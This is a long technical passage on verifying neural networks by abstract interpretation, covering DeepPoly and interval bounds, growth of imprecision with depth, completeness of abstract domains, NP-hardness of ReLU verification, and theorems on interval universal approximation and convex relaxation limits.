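Sigmoid and tanh have S-shaped curves that are steepest at 0 and flatten out on both sides. Let g be either function and let s be the smaller of its slopes at l and u. Then g rises at least as steeply as s everywhere in between, so

g(l) + s(z − l) ≤ g(z) ≤ g(u) − s(u − z).

Both bounds are lines, so back-substitution can use them like the ReLU lines. But these curves have no straight pieces, so the analyser loses some precision at every neuron whose input varies at all. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, also multiply the outputs of sigmoid and tanh neurons. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) reports that linear bounds are harder to compute for these operations than for those in feed-forward networks.

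Softmax turns scores x1, …, xn into probabilities by dividing each e^(xi) by the sum of all of them. Bollig calls it a global activation, since every output depends on every input. An analyser can ignore softmax at the end of a classifier, because it doesn't change which class has the highest score. But the attention layers of transformers, the networks behind language models, use softmax internally, so the analyser has to bound it there. One way is to write output i as 1/Σj e^(xj − xi) and bound the subtractions, exponentials, sum and reciprocal in turn. The exponential and the reciprocal of a positive number are both convex, so a chord bounds each from above and a tangent bounds it from below.

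Each new activation needs a new rule and a proof that the rule is sound. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) use a language model to write the rules and an automatic solver to check them for all possible bounds on the neuron's input. If a rule is unsound, the solver returns a counterexample, which the system passes back to the language model with a score for how far the rule is from being sound. The system produced a DeepPoly rule for HardSigmoid, a piecewise linear version of the sigmoid, for which the researchers knew of no rule that was sound for all inputs. The system accepts only rules that pass the check, so the language model's mistakes slow it down but don't lead it to accept unsound rules.

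### When a smaller input set gives a looser bound

As with zonotopes, a smaller input set can lead to a worse bound under DeepPoly's area rule. Suppose x1 in the running example ranges over [−0.9, 1] instead of [−1, 1]. Then z1 and z2 both range over [−1.9, 2]. Now u is larger than −l, so the rule switches both lower lines from slope 0 to slope 1, and the lower bound becomes

f ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≥ −1.8.

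The lower bound has fallen from 0 to −1.8, while the upper bound has improved only from 3 to 2.97. A smaller cut to the input range would have loosened the lower bound even more. If x1 ranges over [−1 + δ, 1] for a tiny positive δ, the lower bound is −2 + 2δ, so it drops from 0 to almost −2 as soon as δ is positive. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* warns more generally that a minor change in l and u can change DeepPoly's output bounds a lot.

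Interval analysis still gives f ≥ 0 here, so intersecting the two results fixes this case. The 2019 version of DeepPoly does not intersect them. When it chooses slope 1, it also lowers the neuron's recorded minimum from 0 to l, because Singh and colleagues require the interval to contain everything the two lines allow.

Intersecting DeepPoly's bounds with interval bounds doesn't always help, either. For the quantity h1 − h2 + x1/2, DeepPoly's lower bound on the original box is −1.5, which is exact because the input (1, −1) attains it. On the smaller box, DeepPoly gives −3.38 and intervals give −2.45, so the combined bound is −2.45, which is still worse than before, although the true minimum hasn't changed. Keeping the old lines is more reliable. Lines that enclose the ReLU on [−2, 2] also enclose it on [−1.9, 2], so an analyser can reuse the slopes from the larger box or start an alpha-CROWN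 search from them. This is useful in branch and bound, which analyses ever smaller pieces of one input set.

A related result in program analysis concerns the monotonicity of the program rather than the analyser. Campion, Dalla Preda and colleagues (2024) prove in *Monotonicity and the Precision of Program Analysis* that if a program's output only rises, or only falls, as its inputs increase, then a precise interval analysis of it exists. ReLU is one of their examples. The absolute value is not monotone, and interval analysis can lose precision on it. The inputs −7 and 7 both give 7, but the smallest interval containing them is [−7, 7], for which the best interval result is [0, 7].

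The running example contains that counterexample, since setting x1 to 0 leaves f = |x2|. If all the weights of a ReLU network were non-negative, the network would be monotone and plain intervals would give its exact output range. Trained networks mix positive and negative weights, so this rarely applies to them. DeepPoly's jump has a different cause. ReLU is monotone, and the jump comes entirely from the rule that selects the line.

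### Growth with width and depth

A network with random weights gives a rough idea of how fast interval analysis loses precision as layers are added. The network has L linear layers with n neurons each and no activations. Its weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n, and each input can vary by up to r on either side of its centre. Biases shift the ranges without widening them, so they can be ignored.

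If the inputs of a neuron have intervals of radius r, its output interval has radius r(|w1| + … + |wn|). The average absolute value of such a weight is √(2/(πn)), so the sum is close to √(2n/π). For n = 1,000 this is about 25, and it varies by only 2% or so between neurons. Every layer multiplies the radius by this factor, so after L layers

interval radius ≈ r(2n/π)^(L/2).

The true range depends on the product of the weight matrices, M = W_L⋯W_1. Multiplying a vector of length 1 by one of these random matrices gives a vector with n entries of variance 1/n, whose length is again close to 1. Each row of M therefore looks like a row of a single layer, however many layers there are. The true radius is r times the sum of the absolute values in a row of M, which gives

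true radius ≈ r(2n/π)^(1/2).

| Width n | Layers L | Interval radius | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 32,000 r | 8 r |
| 100 | 10 | 1 billion r | 8 r |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 million r | 25 r |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 trillion r | 25 r |

The true radius is already a worst case, in which every input moves in the most harmful direction. If the inputs moved at random within their intervals, the output would typically change by only about 0.6r.

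Interval analysis takes the absolute value of each weight matrix before multiplying them, giving |W_L|⋯|W_1|, so positive and negative contributions can never cancel. Back-substitution multiplies the matrices first and takes absolute values once, at the input, so its bounds on linear layers are exact for any weights.

Any loss that remains in a ReLU network comes from unstable neurons, as *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) notes. The random model can also estimate how large this loss is. Suppose that every z in a layer ranges over [−R, R], so that every neuron is unstable. The upper line is then z/2 + R/2, and the lower line can have slope 0. When the analyser bounds a neuron in the next layer from above, each positive weight contributes the constant R/2 times that weight. The positive weights add up to about half of √(2n/π), so the constants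 alone come to

R·√(2n/π)/4,

or 6.3R for n = 1,000. Interval analysis would give 12.6R. If every neuron is unstable, linear bounds therefore still grow exponentially with depth, and they gain only about a factor of two per layer over intervals.

The bounds loosen much less when most neurons are stable. If only 5% are unstable, the constants add about 0.3R instead of 6.3R. But wide bounds in one layer make more neurons in the next layer unstable, which widens the bounds further. Linear bounds can therefore be nearly exact for a small input set and almost useless for a moderately larger one.

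Trained weights are not independent, so these formulas don't predict the bounds for any particular network. The loss from intervals can be zero, as with non-negative weights, or far larger than the formula gives, if the layers almost completely cancel each other. Training strongly affects the size of this loss. The 2025 monograph warns that a domain may prove a property of a large network and fail to prove it for a smaller one.

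Running times published in November 2026 offer some evidence of this influence. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) timed BoxPoly, a variant of DeepPoly that skips back-substitution for every neuron that intervals already show to be stable. They ran it on two copies of ResNet18, an image classifier with 558,080 neurons in this version. One was trained with DiffAI, a certified training method, which uses bounds computed by an analyser during training. The other was trained on adversarial examples.

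BoxPoly took 146 milliseconds per image on the first copy and 5,011 on the second, even though the perturbations for the second were 25 times smaller. Ordinary DeepPoly, which does the full computation for every neuron, took about 8 seconds on both. BoxPoly's times probably differed because intervals could settle far more neurons in the network trained with DiffAI.

### Speed and size in 2025 and 2026

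By 2025, according to the monograph, specialised domains could handle networks with millions of neurons or more than 100 layers. In 2018, a zonotope analysis took Singh and colleagues 133 seconds. Scepter, the system behind the 2026 timings, does the same kind of analysis on a network of almost the same size in 67 milliseconds, using a single graphics processor. The table gives Scepter's times per image for several methods.

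| Network | Neurons | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | Zonotopes | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 0.04 ms | 0.07 ms | 0.36 ms | 0.66 ms |
| ResNet18 | 558,080 | 79 ms | 86 ms | 21 s | 8 s |
| ResNet34 | 967,680 | 117 ms | 132 ms | Did not finish | 45 s |
| ResNet50 | 2.9 million | 129 ms | 156 ms | Did not finish | 190 s |
| VGG-16 | 13.6 million | 2.4 s | 2.4 s | Did not finish | 909 s |

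DeepPoly takes about 1,500 times as long as interval propagation on ResNet50 because it runs back-substitution from so many neurons. CROWN-IBP is nearly as fast as interval propagation on the large networks, but it takes its l and u from the intervals. If these widen as they do in the random model, almost every neuron in a deep network will look unstable, so CROWN-IBP suits networks whose training has kept intervals tight.

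None of the earlier DeepPoly implementations in the comparison completed ResNet50 or VGG-16. On the networks they did complete, Scepter was on average 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA and 6.6 times faster than GPUPoly, two widely used tools. Scepter computes the same bounds as the earlier implementations, apart from rounding, and is faster because it plans the computation in advance.

A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position of an image, so they need to be stored only once. But the lines that bound each ReLU have different slopes at different positions, so back-substitution through them gives each position its own coefficients. The next convolution then makes each neuron's expression depend on a wider patch of the image. The architecture alone still determines which coefficients can be nonzero, so Scepter computes this pattern once and reuses the resulting program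 for any weights and any input set.

The largest tests used tiny perturbations. Each pixel could change by up to 0.00004 on ResNet50 and 0.000075 on VGG-16, which is about a hundredth and a fiftieth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file (about 0.004). The running times show that linear bounds can now be computed for networks of this size, at least for perturbations this small.

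## Completeness, or when abstraction loses nothing

Interval analysis loses precision when it adds values that depend on the same inputs, and linear bounds lose precision at unstable ReLUs. Program analysis has a general theory of when such losses occur, in which an analysis without them is called "complete". Researchers who verify neural networks use "complete" for a different property.

### Two properties called completeness

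Decision completeness is a verifier's ability to settle every query, given enough time. Domain completeness describes a function f together with an abstract domain. It holds if, for every set of inputs C,

α(f(C)) = α(f(γ(α(C)))).

The left side applies f to C and then abstracts the result. The right side first replaces C with everything its description stands for, so it is at least as large as the left. If the two sides are equal, starting from the description instead of C loses no information that α would have kept.

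*Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2023) gives the example of casting out nines, which schoolchildren once used to check their arithmetic. The description of a whole number is its remainder after division by 9, found by adding its digits repeatedly until a single digit is left (a 9 counts as 0). In 347 × 28 = 9,716, the digits of 347 reduce to 5 and those of 28 to 1, so the digits of the product should reduce to 5 × 1 = 5, and they do. For any sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, calculating with remainders gives exactly the remainder of the true answer.

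The check still misses some mistakes. If a child swaps two digits and writes 9,176, the remainder is also 5. Domain completeness doesn't measure this loss, because it compares the analysis only with the abstraction of the exact result. Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni point out in *How fitting is your abstract domain?* that a domain whose only description is "any value" is complete for every function, although it gives no information.

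Domain completeness doesn't guarantee that a verifier can answer a query. Suppose a network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and outputs x + 0.5 and x. Intervals give the exact range of each output, [−0.5, 1.5] and [−1, 1], but these ranges overlap, so they can't prove that the first output is always larger. Domain completeness rules out false alarms when the domain can express the output condition exactly, but intervals can't express a comparison between two outputs. Conversely, a verifier that splits queries into cases can be decision-complete even though each of its bounds is loose.

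Useful complete abstractions of real systems are rare, but Monniaux describes one for processor caches. A cache with four lines keeps the four memory blocks that the processor used most recently. If it holds a, b, c and d, from newest to oldest, and the processor needs a new block e, d drops out. To predict whether a is still in the cache, an analyser only needs to know which blocks the processor has used since it last used a, not their order or which older blocks are in the cache. Where several such sets are possible, the analyser can keep only the largest and the smallest. None of these simplifications affects the answer about a. Because the exact result is unique, the developers could compare their analyser with a slower tool, and a disagreement exposed a subtle bug. However, the analysis is exact only for a model that ignores the program's data.

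### Finding the step that loses precision

Domain completeness is a strong requirement because it must hold for all inputs. Giacobazzi and colleagues report that, for a general-purpose programming language, the only domains complete for every program are the two trivial ones, which keep either every detail or none. In 2021 Bruni, Giacobazzi, Gori and Ranzato introduced local completeness, which requires the equation to hold only for one given input set. If each step of a computation is locally complete on the set that reaches it, the whole analysis loses no precision.

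In the running example, the affine step is locally complete for intervals because it starts from a box, which the domain describes exactly. The step's possible outputs (z1, z2) form a diamond, which the analyser replaces with the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. The ReLUs turn the diamond into the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the square into [0, 2] × [0, 2]. This second square is the smallest box around the triangle, so the ReLU step is locally complete too. The final addition gives [0, 2] on the triangle but [0, 4] on the square, so the entire loss occurs there. If some input also produced the pair (2, 2), the addition would lose nothing on the same square.

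Intervals are complete for ReLU on every input set, because ReLU is continuous and never decreases, but they lose precision on some input set for any neuron with at least two nonzero weights. Convex sets are complete for affine maps, since mapping a convex hull gives the convex hull of the mapped points, but they are not complete for ReLU. For example, ReLU sends the points (−1, 1) and (1, −1) to (0, 1) and (1, 0). The segment between the original points passes through (0, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, but (0, 0) is not on the segment between the new points. A network layer combines an affine map with ReLU, so neither domain is complete for layers in general.

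In 2022, Campion, Dalla Preda and Giacobazzi relaxed the equation to partial completeness, which allows the two sides to differ by at most ε in a chosen distance. If the distance between two intervals is the largest difference between corresponding endpoints, the addition in the running example is partially complete on the triangle with ε = 2.

Giacobazzi and colleagues propose another measure, adequacy, which only requires the result of the analysis to lie strictly inside a chosen description. Adequacy is closer to what a verification query requires. The interval [0, 4] is adequate for the limit [0, 5], and it proves that f never exceeds 5 even though the analysis is incomplete.

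### Refining or simplifying a domain

Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari showed in 2000 how to make a domain complete for a given function by adding as few descriptions as possible (refinement) or removing as few as possible (simplification). Under mild conditions on the function, each method has a unique best result.

For every output description, refinement adds to the input domain the largest set of inputs that the function maps into that description. For the addition h1 + h2 and an output interval [a, b], this set is the strip where a ≤ h1 + h2 ≤ b. The refined domain therefore consists of boxes with an extra pair of bounds on h1 + h2. Octagons already include these bounds, which is why they gave the exact upper bound on f earlier.

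Going back one more step requires much more. For b ≥ 0, the condition ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ b is equivalent to three inequalities together:

z1 ≤ b, z2 ≤ b, and z1 + z2 ≤ b.

For k neurons, the same condition takes 2ᵏ − 1 inequalities, one for each non-empty group of neurons. Lower bounds are harder still. For a > 0, ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≥ a holds if at least one of z1, z2 and z1 + z2 is at least a, and the points that satisfy this form a non-convex region.

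One step further back, through the affine map, the refinement adds the set of all inputs (x1, x2) for which f is at most b. Finding that set was the verifier's original task. Giacobazzi and colleagues note that the problem is general, because the construction requires computing the function, which may be impossible for programs. The construction is useful because it shows which facts an analysis is missing.

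Simplification avoids this drawback but can remove everything useful. For addition on boxes, it deletes each output interval unless the input pairs whose sums fall in that interval form a box. Only the empty set and "any value" remain.

An analyser can also refine a domain for a single input set, which is called abstract interpretation repair. This usually needs fewer new descriptions, but Giacobazzi and colleagues report that there is in general no simplest repair.

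### Why no algorithm can list the complete programs

Local completeness is easier to satisfy than domain completeness but no easier to recognise. In *Elusive but Coverable*, Carpenter and Giacobazzi (2026) fix an abstract domain and a non-empty input set that the domain can't describe exactly. They prove that, unless "any value" is the domain's only description, no algorithm can list all the programs that are locally complete on that set and no others. The same is true of the programs that are locally incomplete on it.

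The proof uses the halting problem. The interval description of the input set {0, 10} is [0, 10], which also contains 7. For any program P, we can build a program Q that, on input 7, runs P on P's own text and returns 100 if P halts. On every other input, Q runs forever.

- If P halts, Q returns nothing for 0 or 10 but returns 100 for a member of [0, 10], so Q is locally incomplete.
- If P never halts, Q never returns anything, so Q is locally complete.

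An algorithm that listed the locally complete programs would therefore list every P that never halts on its own text, which no algorithm can do. For the incomplete programs, Carpenter and Giacobazzi let Q immediately return 100 on input 7, but return it on other inputs only after P halts. Q is then incomplete exactly when P never halts.

An algorithm can still list a representative selection of locally complete programs. Carpenter and Giacobazzi transform any program into a locally complete one by suppressing some of its outputs. On an input within the description of the input set, the new program returns the original output only after checking that this output belongs to the description of the outputs on the actual input set. Otherwise it runs forever. For example, suppose a program returns 100 on input 7 and runs forever on all other inputs. If 7 is in the description but not in the actual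 input set, the new program never returns anything. Applying the transformation to all programs gives a list that misses some locally complete programs but includes at least one for every function they compute. This works for domains such as intervals, where a computer can check whether a value belongs to a description.

### For networks, the obstacle is cost

The halting argument fails for feed-forward networks, since they always halt. If a ReLU network's weights are rational, an algorithm can find its exact output range over a box by going through every combination of active and inactive neurons. For each combination the network is affine, so a linear program finds the largest and smallest outputs. The algorithm can then compare the exact range with the one from an interval analysis to check whether the analysis lost precision.

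The running example has four combinations of active and inactive neurons. f is 2x1 when both neurons are active, x1 + x2 or x1 − x2 when only one is, and 0 when neither is, so it is at most 2 in every case. But k unstable neurons can have up to 2ᵏ combinations, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

In the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex, Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding such queries is NP-complete. The difficulty already appears with a single hidden layer. Consider 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "A or not B or C". Represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For this clause, let s = A + (1 − B) + C. The quantity

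1 − ReLU(1 − s)

equals 1 if s is at least 1 and equals s otherwise. For inputs of 0 and 1, it is therefore 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false.

Inputs such as 0.5 would allow a network to cheat, so for each variable x add

ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x),

which equals |2x − 1| and reaches 1 only when x is 0 or 1. With m clauses and n variables, the sum of all these terms is at most m + n. It reaches m + n exactly when the inputs are a choice of true and false that satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the output reaches m + n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

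Deciding whether the output reaches m + n for some input is NP-hard, so deciding the opposite, whether it stays below m + n for all inputs, is coNP-hard. The difference matters in practice because a counterexample is easy to check, while a proof that none exists may be very long.

The hardness result also limits every possible abstract domain. Suppose a domain could describe boxes and output bounds, was complete for all affine and ReLU steps, and kept its descriptions and running time polynomial in the size of the network. It could then be used to compute exact output ranges, and so solve 3-SAT, in polynomial time. No such domain exists unless P = NP, which few researchers expect. Finite unions of polyhedra can exactly represent the sets of values that a ReLU network computes, but the number of polyhedra can grow exponentially.

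The interval domain describes the input box exactly, so the network as a whole is always locally complete on that box, and the best interval transformer for the whole network would return the exact range. This does not help either, because that transformer is hard to compute. Analysers work layer by layer instead, and the sets that reach the later layers are rarely boxes.

### One function, several formulas

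Because precision depends on the individual steps, two formulas for the same function can give different bounds. ReLU(t) equals (t + |t|)/2, and half the sum of |x1 + x2| and |x1 − x2| is the larger of |x1| and |x2|. The running example is therefore also

f = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|).

Suppose the analyser has exact interval rules for absolute value and maximum. Both |x1| and |x2| lie in [0, 1], so their maximum does too, and adding x1 gives [−1, 2]. The ReLU formula gave [0, 4]. The new upper bound is exact, but the lower bound is worse, because the analyser no longer knows that |x1| must be 1 when x1 is −1. Moving x1 inside the maximum fixes this:

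f = max(2·ReLU(x1), x1 + |x2|).

The two arguments have ranges [0, 2] and [−1, 2], so the result is [0, 2], which is exact.

Intersecting [0, 4] and [−1, 2] also gives [0, 2]. *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis* (Kincaid and Zhu, 2026) describes earlier work that combines program analyses in the same way. That work analyses a program twice, once as written and once after a linear change of variables, and keeps everything that either analysis proves.

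This sensitivity can surprise users. In one of Kincaid and Zhu's examples, a loop counts from 1 to 5, and a polyhedral analysis finds both limits. When a second variable that has no effect on the counter is added, the analysis loses the lower limit, because widening can react to irrelevant details. Kincaid and Zhu explain that, by Rice's theorem, only trivial analyses that ignore what the program does can guarantee equivalent results for all equivalent programs. They look instead for analyses that respond predictably to particular changes, such as renaming a variable or unrolling a loop.

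Reordering the neurons in a layer of a ReLU network does not change the network's function, its interval bounds or its DeepPoly bounds, apart from rounding. Neither does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

Translating a network into simpler operations can, however, loosen the bounds. The maximum of a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a). If both lie in [0, 1], interval arithmetic on this formula gives [0, 2], while a direct rule for the maximum gives [0, 1]. A similar loss occurs when a compiler translates a program into bytecode. Kincaid and Zhu report that Logozzo and Fähndrich named the absence of this loss "relative completeness" in 2008. An analyser for networks should therefore keep operations such as max pooling intact where it has precise rules for them.

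### Robustness as a form of completeness

Local robustness rules out every change of class, but some changes matter less than others. If a small change to a photograph switches the predicted class from one breed of dog to another, it doesn't matter to a user who only needs to recognise dogs. Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni (2024), in *Adversities in Abstract Interpretation*, model this tolerance as an abstraction ρ of the output, which here would merge all dog breeds into one group. Their abstract robustness requires only that the group stays the same. They tested such weakened forms of robustness on state-of-the-art image classifiers.

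Perturbations can be abstractions too. Let η(x) be the set of all images that become identical to x when every brightness is rounded to one of eight levels. The classifier f is robust at x to changes that rounding would hide if

ρ(f(η(x))) = ρ(f(x)).

This equation has the form of local completeness, with η as the input abstraction and ρ as the output abstraction, meaning that rounding the image loses nothing about the group. The usual box of radius ε doesn't fit exactly, because applying an abstraction a second time should change nothing, while enlarging a set by ε twice enlarges it by 2ε. The equation also doesn't help an analyser compute f(η(x)), which is still the hard part.

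A Lipschitz constant k limits how fast a function can change, since the outputs for two inputs differ by at most k times the distance between the inputs. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, apply the same idea to abstractions of inputs and outputs. For a distance d on each side, they require

d(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(y))) ≤ k·d(η(x), η(y)) for all x and y.

One example is a simple malware detector that counts how often a certain byte occurs in a file and reports the count only as a range of width 10, such as 0–9 or 10–19. The input abstraction ignores the order of the bytes, so reordering them must not change the report. Changing one byte can raise the count from 9 to 10, which moves the upper end of the reported range from 9 to 19, so the constant k is 10.

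This condition implies completeness if only equal descriptions are at distance 0. Here x is a set of inputs, and both abstractions are the one the analyser uses. The set and its description have the same abstraction, so the distance between them is 0. The abstractions of their outputs must then also be at distance 0, whatever k is. They are therefore equal, which is the completeness equation.

This condition is hard for networks to meet with intervals. The triangle and the square in the running example have the same smallest box, but adding the two coordinates gives [0, 2] for the triangle and [0, 4] for the square. Addition therefore fails the condition for every k, and so does any neuron with at least two nonzero weights. Yet every ReLU network has an ordinary Lipschitz constant.

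Campion and colleagues also prove a result that can use those ordinary constants. If the inequality holds for one input abstraction and the analyser uses another, the best transformer loses at most k times the largest distance between an input set and its description. The same reasoning works for a single set. In the running example, if the distance between two points is their largest coordinate difference, the corner (2, 2) of the square is 1 away from the nearest point of the triangle, (1, 1). Addition has Lipschitz constant 2 for this distance, so the loss is at most 2, and the interval analysis loses exactly 2. The guarantee is weaker for a wide layer because k is the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 25 for a neuron with 1,000 inputs in the random model of the previous section.

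Campion and colleagues show that, if η leaves inputs unchanged, the condition with k = 0 is equivalent to abstract robustness at every finite radius. This is far too strong for ordinary image distances. Any two images are a finite distance apart, so the classifier would have to put every image in the same group. Robustness at one fixed radius is weaker, but the condition with a positive k does not imply it. The paper compares these properties using small programs, so its examples don't show how large k would be for a trained classifier. The definition also covers all inputs at once. A query about a single image needs a version restricted to nearby inputs, which Campion and colleagues leave to future work.

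## What theorems say about ReLU networks and convex bounds

For the running example, interval analysis gives [0, 4] with one formula and the exact range [0, 2] with another. Researchers have proved theorems about what such choices can achieve. Some concern which functions have a network that an analyser can bound tightly, and others concern whether any convex relaxation can bound every network exactly.

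### Networks that intervals bound almost exactly

The universal approximation theorem, proved in 1989, states that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set as closely as one likes. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved a version for interval bounds. Let f be a continuous function on such a set and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the set,

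[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ].

Here l and u are the true minimum and maximum of f on B, and n♯(B) is the result of running interval analysis on n. If B is a single point, this is the 1989 theorem.

Interval bounds depend on the formula a network uses as well as the function it computes, so the older theorem is not enough to guarantee tight bounds. Baader and colleagues use a ramp that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. On the inputs [0, 1], interval analysis gives [0, 1.5] for one network that computes this ramp and the exact [0, 1] for another. The formula ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) also computes the ramp, and its interval bounds are exact on every input interval because x appears only once, so the analysis loses no relation between values.

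The construction relies on clipping of this kind. It has four steps:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2, so that f is its minimum plus the sum of the slices.
2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 from one grid point to the next.
3. For each slice, take every box of grid cells on which f lies above the slice, and build a "bump", a small network that equals 1 on the box and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
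4. Add up the bumps for each slice, clip the sum at 1, multiply it by δ/2, and add the slices together.

If f lies well above a slice everywhere on B, then one bump's box contains all of B, and interval arithmetic gives exactly 1 for that bump. The other bumps can only add to this, and clipping brings the total back to exactly 1. If f lies well below the slice on B, every bump is exactly 0. If the slice lies well inside the range of f on B, the slice's true values run from 0 to 1, so the interval [0, 1] is correct. Errors can arise only in the slices next to the minimum and maximum of f on B. At most two slices at each end contribute, so the error is at most δ.

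The bumps have to cover large boxes as well as single grid cells. If B spanned two cells and each cell had only its own bump, interval analysis would give [0, 1] for both bumps, and the lower bound on their sum would be 0 even though f is high on all of B. Covering the larger boxes makes the networks enormous. With ten grid steps per pixel, each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image has 55 possible intervals, which gives more than 10¹³⁰⁰ boxes. Each box that needs a bump takes several thousand neurons. Baader and colleagues present the theorem as an existence proof and leave open how large such networks need to be.

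*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to nearly all common activations. It requires only that the activation can be used to build a non-decreasing function that levels off at both ends. Sigmoid and tanh already level off, and for ReLU, the function ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) levels off at 0 and 1. Multiplying the input of such a function by a large number makes it close to a step, and the bumps can be built from these steps. The resulting networks are somewhat smaller, but their size is still exponential in the size of the domain.

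Wang and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can convert every network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, under the standard assumption that coNP is not contained in NP. If such a method existed, a single interval pass over the new network would give the approximate output range of the original. For networks with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, finding this range to within 1/2 is trivial, because 1/2 is always a close enough guess for both ends. With any smaller tolerance, the problem is harder than the NP-complete problems under the same assumption. Verification therefore stays hard in the worst case even if approximate answers are acceptable.

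### Three points on a line

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, showed that the error δ can't always be removed. Their data set has three inputs, −2, 0 and 2. The network should give a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0, and each sign should hold up to the halfway points −1 and 1. They proved that for every ReLU network, whatever its size or architecture, there is some radius below 1 at which interval analysis fails to prove the correct sign around at least one of the three inputs.

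Suppose such a network existed. Its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output y for two inputs on a line, there is an interval [a, b] strictly between them for which interval analysis returns a range containing y. Applied to −1 and 1, this gives an interval whose range contains 0. But that interval lies within some radius below 1 of the input 0, where the analysis was supposed to prove the output positive.

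The general statement follows by going through the operations that make up a network, of which addition causes the trouble. If h1 + h2 equals y at two different points, then h2 falls by as much as h1 rises between them, so the centre of the smallest box around the two points also has the sum y. The rest of the proof shows that interval analysis already reaches this centre from a slightly smaller input interval.

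Two small networks show how much this costs. The function 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals 1 − |x|, so it has the correct signs up to −1 and 1. On [−r, r] intervals give [1 − 2r, 1], which proves the sign at 0 only for radii below 1/2. A better network uses the clipped ramp

S(t) = ReLU(1 − ReLU((w − t)/(2w))),

which rises from 0 at t = −w to 1 at t = w and is constant elsewhere. Let

f(x) = 2S(x + 1) − 2S(x − 1) − 1.

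Within a distance of 1 − w from 0, the first ramp is exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, so intervals give exactly 1 for f. Beyond that distance the intervals are less precise, but the lower bound stays positive up to a radius of 1 − w/2. With w = 0.02, interval analysis proves the sign at 0 for every radius below 0.99. Steeper ramps bring this limit closer to 1 but never all the way.

The two theorems are compatible because Baader and colleagues choose a network after fixing the error δ, while Mirman and colleagues require one network to work at every radius up to the boundary. Near −1 and 1, the true output is so close to 0 that an error of δ can hide its sign. The output approaches 0 at the boundary, so no fixed positive error is small enough for every radius. A robustness query at a fixed radius short of the boundary can tolerate some error.

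Linear bounds avoid this problem. For 1 − |x| on [−r, r], the upper lines for ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) are (x + r)/2 and (r − x)/2. They add up to r, so the lower bound is 1 − r, which is exact.

With only one hidden layer, intervals fail well before the boundary. Mirman and colleagues place k inputs at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between −1 and 1, and require the network to output exactly the label at each input. For any radius α up to 1, they prove that if

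k ≥ ⌈2/α⌉ + 5,

no network with one hidden layer has interval proofs at radius α for all k inputs. This makes 9 inputs for a radius of 0.5 and 25 for a radius of 0.1. Networks with one hidden layer that really are robust on these inputs exist for any k, but intervals cannot prove it.

The proof tracks the slopes of the neurons. The output must repeatedly alternate between rising and falling, and each change of direction requires some neuron to switch on or off. A neuron that switches on as x increases stays on for all larger x and keeps adding its slope. Towards the ends of the row, many large slopes therefore cancel in the true output, while interval analysis adds their absolute values. At one of the two end points this total exceeds 2/α, so the computed interval is wide enough to contain 0.

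A second hidden layer removes this limit. Clipped ramps level off, so they add no slope further along the line. A network with one ramp for each change of label has exact interval bounds around every input up to a radius of 1 − w, however many inputs there are.

### The limit for one neuron at a time

Methods that relax one ReLU at a time differ in the lines they draw and in how tightly they compute l and u. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) identified the tightest bound any such method can give. It comes from solving linear programs with full triangles, first for the lower and upper bound of every neuron, layer by layer, and then for the output. Zonotopes, DeepPoly and CROWN cannot give a tighter bound than this.

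Some verifiers work with the dual problem, in which every choice of certain multipliers gives a valid lower bound, and search for the best such bound. Salman and colleagues prove that the best dual bound equals the best bound from triangles, even when the verifier takes the dual of the original problem without relaxing the ReLUs. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. This barrier doesn't apply to methods that split queries into cases, or to semidefinite relaxations, which start from a quadratic description of the ReLUs.

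One might hope to avoid the barrier by choosing a suitable network for each function. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* contains a proof that this fails for the maximum of two numbers. The obvious network uses the formula from the previous section,

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

If both inputs lie in [0, 1], the difference x1 − x2 lies in [−1, 1], and the upper line of the ReLU is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Adding x2 gives an upper bound of (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1. By the theorem, no finite ReLU network that computes the maximum has exact triangle bounds on every box.

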